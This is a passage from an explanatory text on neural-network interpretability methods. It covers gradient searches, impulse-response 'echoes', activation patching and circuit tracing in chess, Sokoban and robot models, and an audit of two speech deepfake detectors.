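Gradients can also help an inspector find the disturbance with the largest effect, instead of choosing one beforehand. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the AI model FuXi to search for the starting disturbances that would most change the tracks of tropical cyclones. These disturbances also grew more in WRF, a physics-based model, than the alternatives did, so it is less likely that the search merely exploited a peculiarity of FuXi. Hakim and Masanam left this kind of comparison for later work.

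*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a study by Vonich and Hakim, who used gradients through GraphCast to correct its starting state and reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Calculating the gradient of a forecast error requires knowing the actual weather, so a forecaster could not have made these corrections on the day. The corrections may reveal errors in the reconstructed weather, but they could also compensate for errors in GraphCast. Applying them in a physics-based model would help to separate the two. Such searches look for disturbances that a model amplifies strongly, so they can succeed even though the butterfly effect is missing.

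### The neural echo

An engineer can describe a simple image filter by sending in an *impulse*, an image with one bright pixel, and recording what comes out. If the filter treats every part of every image the same way, one impulse is enough. *The Filter Echo* (Gaa, Weickert and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Dam and Nielsen (2001) to extend this idea to filters that adapt to the image. Such a filter needs a separate impulse response for each pixel. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to neural networks.

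Gaa and colleagues write a filter as u = S·f, where f lists the pixel values that go in and u lists those that come out. S is a table with a row for each output pixel and a column for each input pixel. Take two pixels and the table

| | From input pixel 1 | From input pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output pixel 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| To output pixel 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the input is (10, 20), the output is (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20) = (12, 17). The column for input pixel 1 shows how much that pixel contributes to each output pixel, which is 8 of the 12 in output pixel 1 and 3 of the 17 in output pixel 2. The row for output pixel 1 shows where its 12 came from, with 8 from input pixel 1 and 4 from input pixel 2. Wang and colleagues call a column a *source echo* and a row a *drain echo*.

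Networks also add learned constants, or biases, that don't come from any pixel. The equation therefore becomes

u = S(f)·f + b

where b collects the contribution of all the constants and S(f) means that the table is different for each image. For a convolutional network with ReLUs, Wang and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record which ReLUs are on, because their input is positive, and which are off.
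2. Make an impulse image with 1 at the pixel of interest and 0 everywhere else.
3. Send the impulse through the layers without their biases. At each ReLU, use the recorded state: if it was on for the original image, let the signal through even if it is negative, and if it was off, replace the signal with zero.
4. Save the result as that pixel's column of S. To get a row, start at an output and apply the layers in reverse.
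5. To get b, start with the first layer's bias and send it through the rest of the network with the biases restored.

The impulse is never fed to the network as an ordinary input, because a nearly black image would turn on different ReLUs. A neural echo therefore differs from the measured echoes above, where the whole network computes a new response. The advantage is that S(f)·f + b reproduces the original output exactly.

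In such a network, S is also the table of gradients, so one row of it is a plain gradient heat map before the program takes absolute values. A column shows how changing one pixel would affect all the outputs, which is the information someone needs to design an adversarial image. Wang and colleagues say that their framework also covers transformers and networks without usable gradients. For these, however, the split between S and b depends on the method. For u = f² at f = 3, an inspector could treat one factor of f as a fixed weight and write 9 = 3 × 3 + 0, or use the gradient and write 9 = 6 × 3 − 9. Both are exact, but the weight is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Attention has the same ambiguity because its weights depend on the input they multiply, so a published echo for a transformer needs to state which split it uses.

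The table S is also large. For a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, it has about four billion numbers and takes up 16 gigabytes. Gaa and colleagues compressed the tables of hand-designed filters by a factor of 20 to 100, while Wang and colleagues compute only the rows or columns they need.

Their one experiment used DnCNN, a network that removes noise from images. They trained a 17-layer version on black-and-white images with added noise and compared it with a bilateral filter, a classic method that averages pixels close together and similar in brightness. On a 32-by-32-pixel test image, the mean squared error was 2.08 for the network and 15.46 for the filter, although they had tuned the filter to minimise that error. The source echo they show suggests that, like the filter, the network spreads a pixel's value mainly to nearby pixels of similar brightness.

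The example shows that the method can produce a readable picture, but it is too narrow to establish how DnCNN works in general. It uses one tiny image with only two underlying shades and shows the echo of a single pixel. With only two shades, it is hard to tell how the network would treat moderately similar pixels. The lower error shows that the network removed the noise better, but it does not show that the echo explains why. Wang and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and say they are working on other networks and tasks.

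### Frozen switches in the detector

The detector has a single output, so its S has one row with two numbers. At (1, 1), the input to h1 is −1 and its ReLU is off. The neural echo is therefore

y = 0·x1 + 0·x2 + 1

S is zero, so the whole output comes from the bias. The frozen equation is correct for small changes, and it correctly predicts that removing either sign alone leaves the output at 1. But removing both signs turns h1 on and the output falls to 0, while the frozen equation still gives 1.

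At (0, 0), the ReLU is on and the equation is y = 1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0. The table compares both equations with the detector's real output.

| Input | Real output | Echo recorded at (1, 1) | Echo recorded at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each equation is exact where the inspector recorded it and wrong at the opposite corner. She could find this out by making the real change and comparing the measured response with the predicted one. A large gap means ReLUs have switched on or off along the way.

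With only two signs, an inspector can test every combination. But a photograph cut into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the network's answer might change only when five patches are hidden together. RISE samples large combinations at random, but most of its masks also hide patches irrelevant to the question. A practical compromise is to group the patches by what they show, such as all the visible parts of a chest tube, and remove each group together.

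## Tracing: finding which internal parts carry a decision

Erasing a chest tube from a scan can show that a diagnostic network relies on the tube, but not which internal parts pass that evidence to the output. To find those parts, an inspector can run the network on both versions of the scan and copy activations from one run into the other. This is called *patching*. Tracing uses many patches to follow a decision through the network. Patching can also test whether the network uses the information that a probe detects.

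### Copying one activation across

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and give different outputs. One is the *original*, and the other is the *donor*.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite one activation with the donor's value and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Calculate the share of the difference that the patch recovers: (patched − original) / (donor − original), where each term is an output.
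5. Repeat with other activations, other pairs of inputs and a matched control.

Suppose the "collapsed lung" logit is 4 for the original scan, −1 for the donor and 1 after the patch. The share is (1 − 4) / (−1 − 4) = 0.6. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it was enough to produce the donor's output. Shares can be negative or above 1, and those of different parts need not add up to 1. If the two outputs are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the share means little.

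In the two-input detector, take (1, 1) as the original and (0, 0) as the donor. Copying h1 changes it from 0 to 1, which takes y from 1 to 0, a share of 1. Copying h2 does nothing, but h2 is 0 for both inputs, so this patch could not have changed y. A fairer test uses (1, 0) as the original, where h2 is 1. Copying h2 from (0, 0) changes it to 0 and still leaves y at 1, while copying h1 takes y to 0. Before reporting that a part has no effect, an inspector should check that its activation differed between the two runs.

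The donor should match the original position by position. For a protein, that means a sequence of the same length with one amino acid changed. For a photograph, it could be the same picture with one object erased, though this raises the problem of fill-in values again.

Some studies use no donor and set the activation to zero, which is called zero ablation. This can miss an important part. At (1, 1), h1 is already 0, so setting it to zero has no effect even though h1 carries the decision. Using the average activation instead can produce an output that the detector never gives in ordinary use. The average of h1 over the four natural inputs is 0.25, which gives y = 0.75.

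### Inserting a part and removing it

Inserting an activation by patching tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In the detector, h1 passes both tests. Copying its value from (1, 1) into (0, 0) switches the warning on, and copying it the other way switches the warning off.

The two tests can give different results if the network has a backup. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3, that equals h1 on every input, and change the output to y = ReLU(1 − h1 − h3). The modified detector gives the same answers as the old one on all four natural inputs. Inserting h1 = 1 into the run on (1, 1) still changes y to 0. But setting h1 to zero in the run on (0, 0) leaves y at 0, because h3 is still active. Removing h3 alone has no effect either. An inspector who only removed single units would conclude that neither mattered, although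 removing both changes the answer.

Removing a part can also trigger a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate. If removing a single part has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing. In the two types of chess puzzle where Cruz found no important head, several heads may share the work, or some may take over when others are removed. Removing heads in pairs could help test these explanations, but Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs.

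### From single patches to paths

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a *circuit* as the smallest part of a network that performs a given task. A circuit consists of units or larger components and the connections between them. In one image classifier, for example, units that detect curves feed later units that detect more complex shapes.

Patching one unit changes everything it feeds into. To test a single connection, the inspector sends the donor's value along that connection only and keeps the original values everywhere else. Suppose the original input is (1, 0) and the donor is (0, 0). If she sends the donor's x1 = 0 only to h1, h1 becomes 1 and y falls to 0. If she sends it only to h2, h2 becomes 0 and y stays at 1. x1 therefore affects the decision through h1.

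In a larger network, the investigator first patches single parts to find which ones affect the behaviour, then tests the connections between them. Finally, she replaces the activations outside the proposed circuit with values from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour remains.

If there are too many patches to run, she can estimate each one's effect by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to an activation by the difference between that activation's donor and original values. For h1 at (1, 1), this gives −1 × (1 − 0) = −1, which is exact. If she replaces both signs, though, the estimate is 0, the same failure as in the plain gradient map. Gradients are useful for making a shortlist, which she should check with real patches.

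### Future moves in a chess network

Leela usually works with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the network that proposes moves, which takes one position as input and runs once. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead to future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

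They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next turn after the opponent replies. In one of their puzzles, a white knight moves to g6, a black pawn captures it and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela takes the checkmate into account when it chooses the knight move, disturbing its activations on h4 should make that choice less likely.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They removed puzzles that a much smaller network could solve and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. To make a donor for each puzzle, they added or removed a pawn or moved another piece. They chose changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. They wanted changes whose importance only becomes clear with calculation.

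They then patched one square at one layer at a time, copying from the changed board into the original. In early layers, the square with the changed piece had the largest effect. In late layers, the square where the first move lands did. In the middle layers, the third move's square stood out. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, even though taking the maximum inflates this figure.

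Next they traced how the information moves. One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

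Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes each puzzle's third move and blocked nearly all the information leaving that move's destination square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the result is not just due to removing a lot of attention. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of Leela.

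Together, these experiments are good evidence that information on the third move's square affects Leela's choice in these puzzles. It is less certain that Leela represents a sequence of moves. In the example, h4 already matters on the current board because a rook can reach it and attack the king from there. A rule of thumb that recognises such squares could produce some of the same effects. Cruz acknowledges that his follow-up experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

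The choice of puzzles also limits the result. In 83% of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the full collection. When the two moves landed on different squares, most effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

Cruz extended the experiments to longer puzzles. The fifth move's square affected the choice in most puzzle types, and probes could still read the seventh move's square, though not accurately. He also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave about equal probability. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This suggests that Leela stores information about both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. The probabilities must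 add up to 1, so making one line less likely automatically makes the other more likely.

### Correct moves that the last layers override

The original study kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so it could not show what happens when Leela looks ahead and still chooses the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) investigated this with the *logit lens*. This method takes the activations after an intermediate layer, skips the updates from the remaining layers and applies the network's output step. The result is the move Leela would choose if it stopped there. Leela also rescales its activations within each layer, so the researchers kept the remaining layers' rescaling steps.

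Suppose that, before the last layer, the lens gives one move a logit of 3 and the only alternative a logit of 1. The first move then has a probability of 88%. If the last layer subtracts 4 from the first move's logit, its probability falls to 12%, and Leela plays the other move.

Sandmann and colleagues found many real cases of this kind. Using almost the same filters as the earlier study, they collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

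Leela's early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, and most of the correct moves were checks or captures, so the lens alone cannot show that Leela calculated these solutions. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

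They also tested forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still led just before the last layer. When they removed the special weight in L12H12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore contributes to some of the forgotten solutions, but in most of these puzzles the lead did not depend on this weight alone.

Their explanation is that Leela has learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test it, they computed a direction in the activations that makes Leela give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the results for random directions.

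The steering experiment shows that a push towards riskier play can reverse many of the mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that a preference for safety caused them. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push did more than restore lost answers. Sacrifices and direct attacks are common solutions in chess puzzles, and any push towards such moves will help. Sandmann and colleagues say they have not identified exactly how the network implements the preference.

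They did rule out one other explanation, that Leela's training rewards the safe move. Because the network learns to imitate the results of the search program, they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution.

Patching can reveal a working look-ahead mechanism, as it did in the original work, but an inspector cannot assume that the mechanism will determine Leela's move. To predict the move, she also has to examine what later layers add.

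### A circuit that moves with skill

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested whether the same parts remain responsible when the network's task changes slightly. He studied Maia-3, a different chess network, which imitates human players. It takes a skill rating along with the position, so he could vary the skill without changing any weights. The version he used has eight layers (0 to 7), each with 16 attention heads.

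Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500 and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the total effect of its heads. For example, if heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 5 have a total effect of 1, the average is (2 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 4 = 2.75. If the effect in layer 5 grows to 3, the average rises to 3.5, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

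He first examined forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. For all four pieces, the average moved deeper at every step up in rating. From the lowest rating to the highest, it moved 0.88 layers for knight forks and about 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

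The average also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so the network's growing confidence in good moves does not explain the shift. In a check with the logit lens, which didn't involve removing anything, the logit of a fork took more layers to reach 75% of its final value at higher ratings.

The result comes mainly from one model, and Litman did not test look-ahead directly. It also depends on removing heads, so backups could mask part of each head's effect. Still, an inspector who mapped the fork circuit at a rating of 700 would underestimate two heads that matter a lot at 2,500. Inspectors who make claims about a circuit should therefore state the settings under which they tested it.

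### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of how moves change the board. The network's activations form grids that match the board's 8 by 8 squares, and it updates them three times before each move.

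The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed routes across the board. When the researchers made the player wait five turns before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

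They then tested whether the routes affect behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, and added the probes' directions to the activations. On the short route, they added the direction for "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the direction for going that way. The intervention succeeded if the network completed the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the success rates, with those for the control in brackets.

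| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random directions often worked too. The levels had only two sensible routes, so a disturbance that spoiled the short one may have been enough to send the player along the other. More than half of the 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 could come from disturbing the network in any way, so without the control an inspector might mistake that figure for strong evidence. The result for boxes in layer 3 is much more convincing. Success also varied widely between random directions, so a control that used only one could easily mislead.

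Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a representation of its plan that affects behaviour and predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights and found channels that each stand for pushing a box in one direction. A high activation on a square means a box there will go that way. The weights between these channels extend a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target. At an obstacle, negative values travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

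This is closer to a full explanation than the evidence from Leela, because it describes how the network builds and corrects a plan as well as where it stores one. Taufeeque and colleagues still call their account partial. Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well, since each square of the board has a matching place in the network.

### Changing how a robot moves

Some robot controllers take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Developers often build them from models already trained on images and text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used this earlier training to find units related to speed and height.

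Häon and colleagues studied layers in which each unit adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the unit's activation, to the network's activations. They converted each list into scores for words, much as the logit lens converts a whole layer. They then grouped units whose lists gave high scores to words related to "slow" or "fast" and set those units' activations to a fixed value while the controller ran.

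Across ten simulated tasks with a controller called OpenVLA, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average when the "fast" units were switched on than when the "slow" ones were. This comparison shows that the two groups have different effects, but not whether either one changed the robot's normal speed.

The experiments with a real arm did include normal behaviour and randomly chosen units for comparison. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group produced the slowest predicted movements, while random units made little difference. The "high" and "fast" groups also resembled normal behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the controller may already treat its usual movement as high and fast.

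In the speed test, the arm carried out the normal movement at each step while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done, so the arm itself did not slow down. A robot that moved more slowly would see different camera images at the next step, which might change its later movements. The height test avoided this problem because the arm followed the steered movements, but it covered only ten runs per condition with one toy.

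As with the steered antibody models, it is unclear whether the controller normally relies on these units. Patching would test this better. An inspector could record one run with slow arm movement and one with fast movement, then copy the activations of the "slow" units between the runs at matching points.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An inspector can also patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole unit, which helps when superposition spreads a feature over several units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this kind of patch can create an illusion. The chosen direction may combine a unit that carries the information but does not affect the output with a unit that affects the output but normally does not respond to that information. The patch then changes the output through a route that the network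 does not ordinarily use.

The original detector has exactly this weakness, because h2 tells the first sign alone from the second alone but has no effect on the output. Suppose an inspector takes the second sign alone as the original, where (h1, h2) is (0, 0), and the first sign alone as the donor, where it is (0, 1). She patches only the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The calculation has three steps:

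1. The difference between donor and original is (0, 1).
2. The part of that difference along the chosen direction is (0.5, 0.5).
3. Adding it to the original gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.5, so y = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The output has fallen from 1 to 0.5 because h2 supplied information about the sign's identity and h1 supplied the effect on the output. An inspector might wrongly conclude from this drop that the detector uses the sign's identity. Copying either unit alone, or both together, leaves y at 1. No natural input produces these hidden activations or this output, which is another reason to doubt that conclusion.

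In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how widely the argument applies. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the examples found in practice to how the researchers had trained and evaluated the directions. The detector shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common in large networks. An inspector who patches a direction should also patch the units it combines, separately and together, and test the direction on inputs not used to find it.

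### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every patching test may not be the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to list every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation.

In the modified detector with the extra unit h3, for example, an inspector can keep either h1 or h3 and remove the other without changing the answers on any of the four natural inputs. Each unit alone therefore gives a complete circuit by the usual test, and choosing the smallest circuit does not help because both are equally small.

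An unnatural input can make either circuit's output differ from the full network's. At (0.5, 0), h1 and h3 are both 0.5, so the full network outputs 0, while either circuit alone outputs 0.5. But no input can tell the two circuits apart, because h1 and h3 are always equal. Either circuit is enough for predicting the detector's answers, but someone who wants to disable the mechanism has to find both.

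## A worked audit of two speech detectors

An inspector can check every claim about the two-input detector by hand, but with a real network she has to choose a layer, a test and a control, and each choice can change her conclusion. Gavin Lee's report *Watching the Wrong Thing* gives several examples from an audit of two networks that classify speech as real or synthetic. Lee posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 August 2026, after a short project with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The report is unreviewed and covers only two models, and some results for the second come from a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. There appears to be no published replication yet. The report links to a repository with the code, results and experiment log.

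### Two front ends and one back end

Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, introduced the smaller model, which has 297,866 parameters. It takes about four seconds of sound and processes it in five steps:

1. Seventy filters split the waveform into frequency bands. Convolutional layers turn the result into a grid, with frequency along one side and time along the other.
2. Two branches process the grid in parallel, using attention. The frequency branch compares frequency bands with one another, and the time branch compares moments.
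3. Pooling layers score the bands and moments and keep only the highest-scoring ones. According to *SpAArSIST* (2026), this concentrates the later steps on the most suspicious parts of the signal.
4. The branches exchange information, and the network summarises the result in an embedding of 160 numbers.
5. A linear layer turns the embedding into one logit for "real" and one for "synthetic".

Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced the filters with XLS-R, a speech model of about 300 million parameters trained on real speech in 128 languages. The resulting detector, SSL-AASIST, has 317,837,834 parameters, about 0.1% of them in the back end.

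Both detectors learned from the same labelled collection, ASVspoof 2019, and their back ends share a design, so findings about one are unusually likely to hold for the other. They still differ in more than the front end. Lee points out that SSL-AASIST also trained on recordings with added noise and distortion. Tak and colleagues describe another difference, which the audit doesn't list. SSL-AASIST takes weighted sums across the grid before the two branches, whereas AASIST takes maxima.

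Even copies of the same model can differ. Jung and colleagues trained AASIST with three random seeds and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of real clips a detector rejects equals the share of synthetic clips it accepts. The average was 1.13%, and the best copy scored 0.83%.

### An accurate probe with an inert direction

Lee trained a linear probe on AASIST's frequency branch, just after the attention layer. The probe separated real from synthetic clips in ASVspoof 2019 with 98.8% accuracy.

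To find out whether AASIST uses the probe's direction, Lee compared it with a second direction that needs no training, the average activations for synthetic clips minus the average for real clips. Adding this difference to the activations of real clips lowered the probability of "real" from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from the activations of synthetic clips raised that probability from 0.107 to 0.885. Random directions of the same length hardly changed either result.

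Pushing along the probe's direction had no effect. At one fixed strength, real clips ended with a probability of 0.033 after a push along the class-average direction, 0.997 after a push along the probe's direction and 0.999 after a random push.

The two directions differ because a probe also takes account of how much each activation varies within a class. A small, reliable difference can separate the classes better than a large, noisy one. If the activations vary independently, the probe's weight for each one is roughly

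weight = difference between class averages / variance within a class

Suppose real and synthetic clips differ on average by 3 in one activation, which has a variance of 10, and by 1 in a second, which has a variance of 0.1. The class-average direction is (3, 1), but the probe's direction is (0.3, 10), which is almost entirely the second activation. Suppose later layers use only the first activation. A push of length 1 along the class-average direction then changes the first activation by 0.95, while an equal push along the probe's direction changes it by 0.03. The probe is the better classifier, but pushing along its direction has almost no effect on the output.

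Lee gives the general version of this formula as the rough explanation for AASIST, but reports no separate test of it.

Measuring the angle between the two directions would not have revealed the problem. Their cosine in AASIST was 0.391 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, perpendicular ones 0). Random directions averaged 0.090, and none of 200 random draws reached 0.391, so an inspector could easily conclude that the probe had found roughly the right direction. In the example with two activations, the probe's direction is nearly useless for changing the output even though the cosine is 0.34.

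#### How often the probe's direction failed

Lee repeated the test at other places in both networks. The table gives the strength at which each direction changed the model's answer.

| Place | Change tested | Class-average direction | Probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, frequency branch | Real to synthetic | 2.12 | Never | Never |
| AASIST, time branch | Real to synthetic | 1.05 | 2.66 | Never |
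| AASIST, embedding | Real to synthetic | 0.68 | 1.31 | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, time branch | Real to synthetic | 1.26 | 2.29 | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, time branch | Synthetic to real | 0.80 | Never | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, frequency branch | Not stated | Never | Never | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, embedding | Both | 0.66 and 0.33 | 1.58 and 1.23 | 2.26 and 1.70 |

The last row is invalid because random directions also changed the answer. Lee counts six valid tests and reports that the probe's direction had no effect in two of them, while the class-average direction worked better in all six. But neither direction changed the answer in SSL-AASIST's frequency branch, so that test doesn't show which works better. The class-average direction therefore worked better in five tests. In three of those, the probe's direction also worked when applied at about twice the strength.

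The report doesn't define the unit of strength. If 1 means the full difference between the class averages, adding that difference once should not have been enough to change AASIST's output in the frequency branch, but it appears to have done so in the first experiment. Without the unit, a reader can't tell whether the shifted activations stayed within the range that natural recordings produce.

Lee also notes that the weaker result isn't new, since Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that class-average directions had more effect than probe directions in language models. The audit adds a speech network and a case where the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues draw a similar distinction for seven audio networks, saying that a linear probe can show that a representation works but not that it is safe to edit.

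*ASVSpoof2021 Stress-Testing with Degraded Channels and Unseen Generators*, a separate study by the GitHub user norwytch, also found information that probes could read but that did not explain the detector's behaviour. Probes on XLS-R could identify almost perfectly, at all 25 layers, which program had generated a synthetic clip. Because this was equally easy at every layer, it could not explain why detection failed more on some new generators than on others. Failures were worse for generators whose speech lay closer to real speech in the embeddings (a rank correlation of −0.60 between distance and failure), though this is also only a correlation.

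### What a random patch does by itself

The direction tests change activations along one line. To compare whole branches, Lee patched in all of a branch's activations at once from a clip of the other class. In SSL-AASIST's time branch, the effect on the answer was 0.895, which suggests that the decision depends mostly on this branch.

The matched control used random activations with the same average and standard deviation as the donor clip's, but with no pattern from any recording. Their effect was 0.645. Subtracting this from the raw effect leaves 0.250, so about 72% of the raw effect came from overwriting the branch with activations of that size, whatever they contained.

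With the same correction, the frequency branch of SSL-AASIST had an effect of only 0.008. In AASIST, the frequency and time branches had nearly equal effects, at 0.312 and 0.306. The AASIST comparison hardly changed when Lee paired every real clip with a different synthetic donor, so it doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual donors.

The correction reduced the ratio of the time branch's effect to the frequency branch's effect in SSL-AASIST from 128 to 31. The time branch clearly has the larger effect, but neither ratio is a stable measure of how much larger, because both divide by a number close to zero. If the frequency branch's effect had been 0.010 instead of 0.008, the corrected ratio would have been 25.

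Subtraction is also only a rough correction, because a real patch has little room to do more if a random patch has already moved the answer most of the way. Lee acknowledges that replacing a whole branch can saturate later layers, so 0.250 may understate the time branch's role. The direction tests avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. Pushing the time branch along the class-average direction changed SSL-AASIST's answer, but doing the same in the frequency branch never did, and random pushes had no such effect in either branch.

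Lee also wanted to test directions after the time branch's pooling layer, but that layer keeps different moments for each recording, so averaging its activations across clips would mix unrelated moments.

### Two failures that look alike from outside

Lee next tested both detectors on ASVspoof 5, a newer collection that was not part of either detector's labelled training data. AASIST misclassified 70.2% of the real clips as synthetic, and SSL-AASIST misclassified 57.6%. The error counts imply that the test used 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic clips. AASIST misclassified 64 of the synthetic clips as real, and SSL-AASIST misclassified none.

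The detectors' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Lee measured it with the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5. AASIST scored 0.656 over all clips but only 0.339 among the real ones, where most errors occurred. It was therefore usually more confident when it wrongly rejected a real speaker than when it correctly accepted one. A company that sent only low-confidence clips to a human reviewer would miss most of these errors. SSL-AASIST scored 0.866 over all clips and 0.582 among the real ones.

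#### Moving the threshold

A detector can fail on new recordings even if it still gives real clips higher scores than synthetic ones. Suppose it gives two real clips probabilities of being real of 0.002 and 0.001, and two synthetic clips 0.0001 and 0.00002. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it labels all four synthetic, but lowering the threshold to 0.0003 makes it classify all four correctly.

If the scores of the two classes overlap, no threshold can separate them. Retraining only the last layer may help, because it changes how the detector combines the 160 numbers in its embedding. Only the difference between the two logits matters, so this means fitting 161 values, one weight for each number and a constant. If that fails, the earlier layers may have to change.

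Lee fitted both repairs on one part of the new data and measured their errors on another.

| Change | AASIST's error rate | SSL-AASIST's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Move the threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Refit the last layer | 23.0% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold removed 85% of SSL-AASIST's errors but only 23% of AASIST's. Refitting the last layer removed 90% of SSL-AASIST's errors and 39% of AASIST's. SSL-AASIST's best threshold was about 0.0003, as in the example.

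Probing each model's embedding explains the difference. On the original collection, the probe separated real from synthetic clips almost perfectly for both models. On the new one, its AUROC was 0.996 for SSL-AASIST but 0.859 for AASIST. SSL-AASIST's embedding still separated the classes, so its main fault was the threshold. AASIST's embedding separated them less well, so changing only the last layer could not fix most of its errors.

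The choice of layer affects this diagnosis. A probe on AASIST's frequency branch scored 0.881, slightly higher than the embedding's 0.859, and would have suggested that an easy repair could remove 48% of the errors. But the last layer receives only the embedding, and refitting that layer removed 39%.

#### How far to trust the diagnosis

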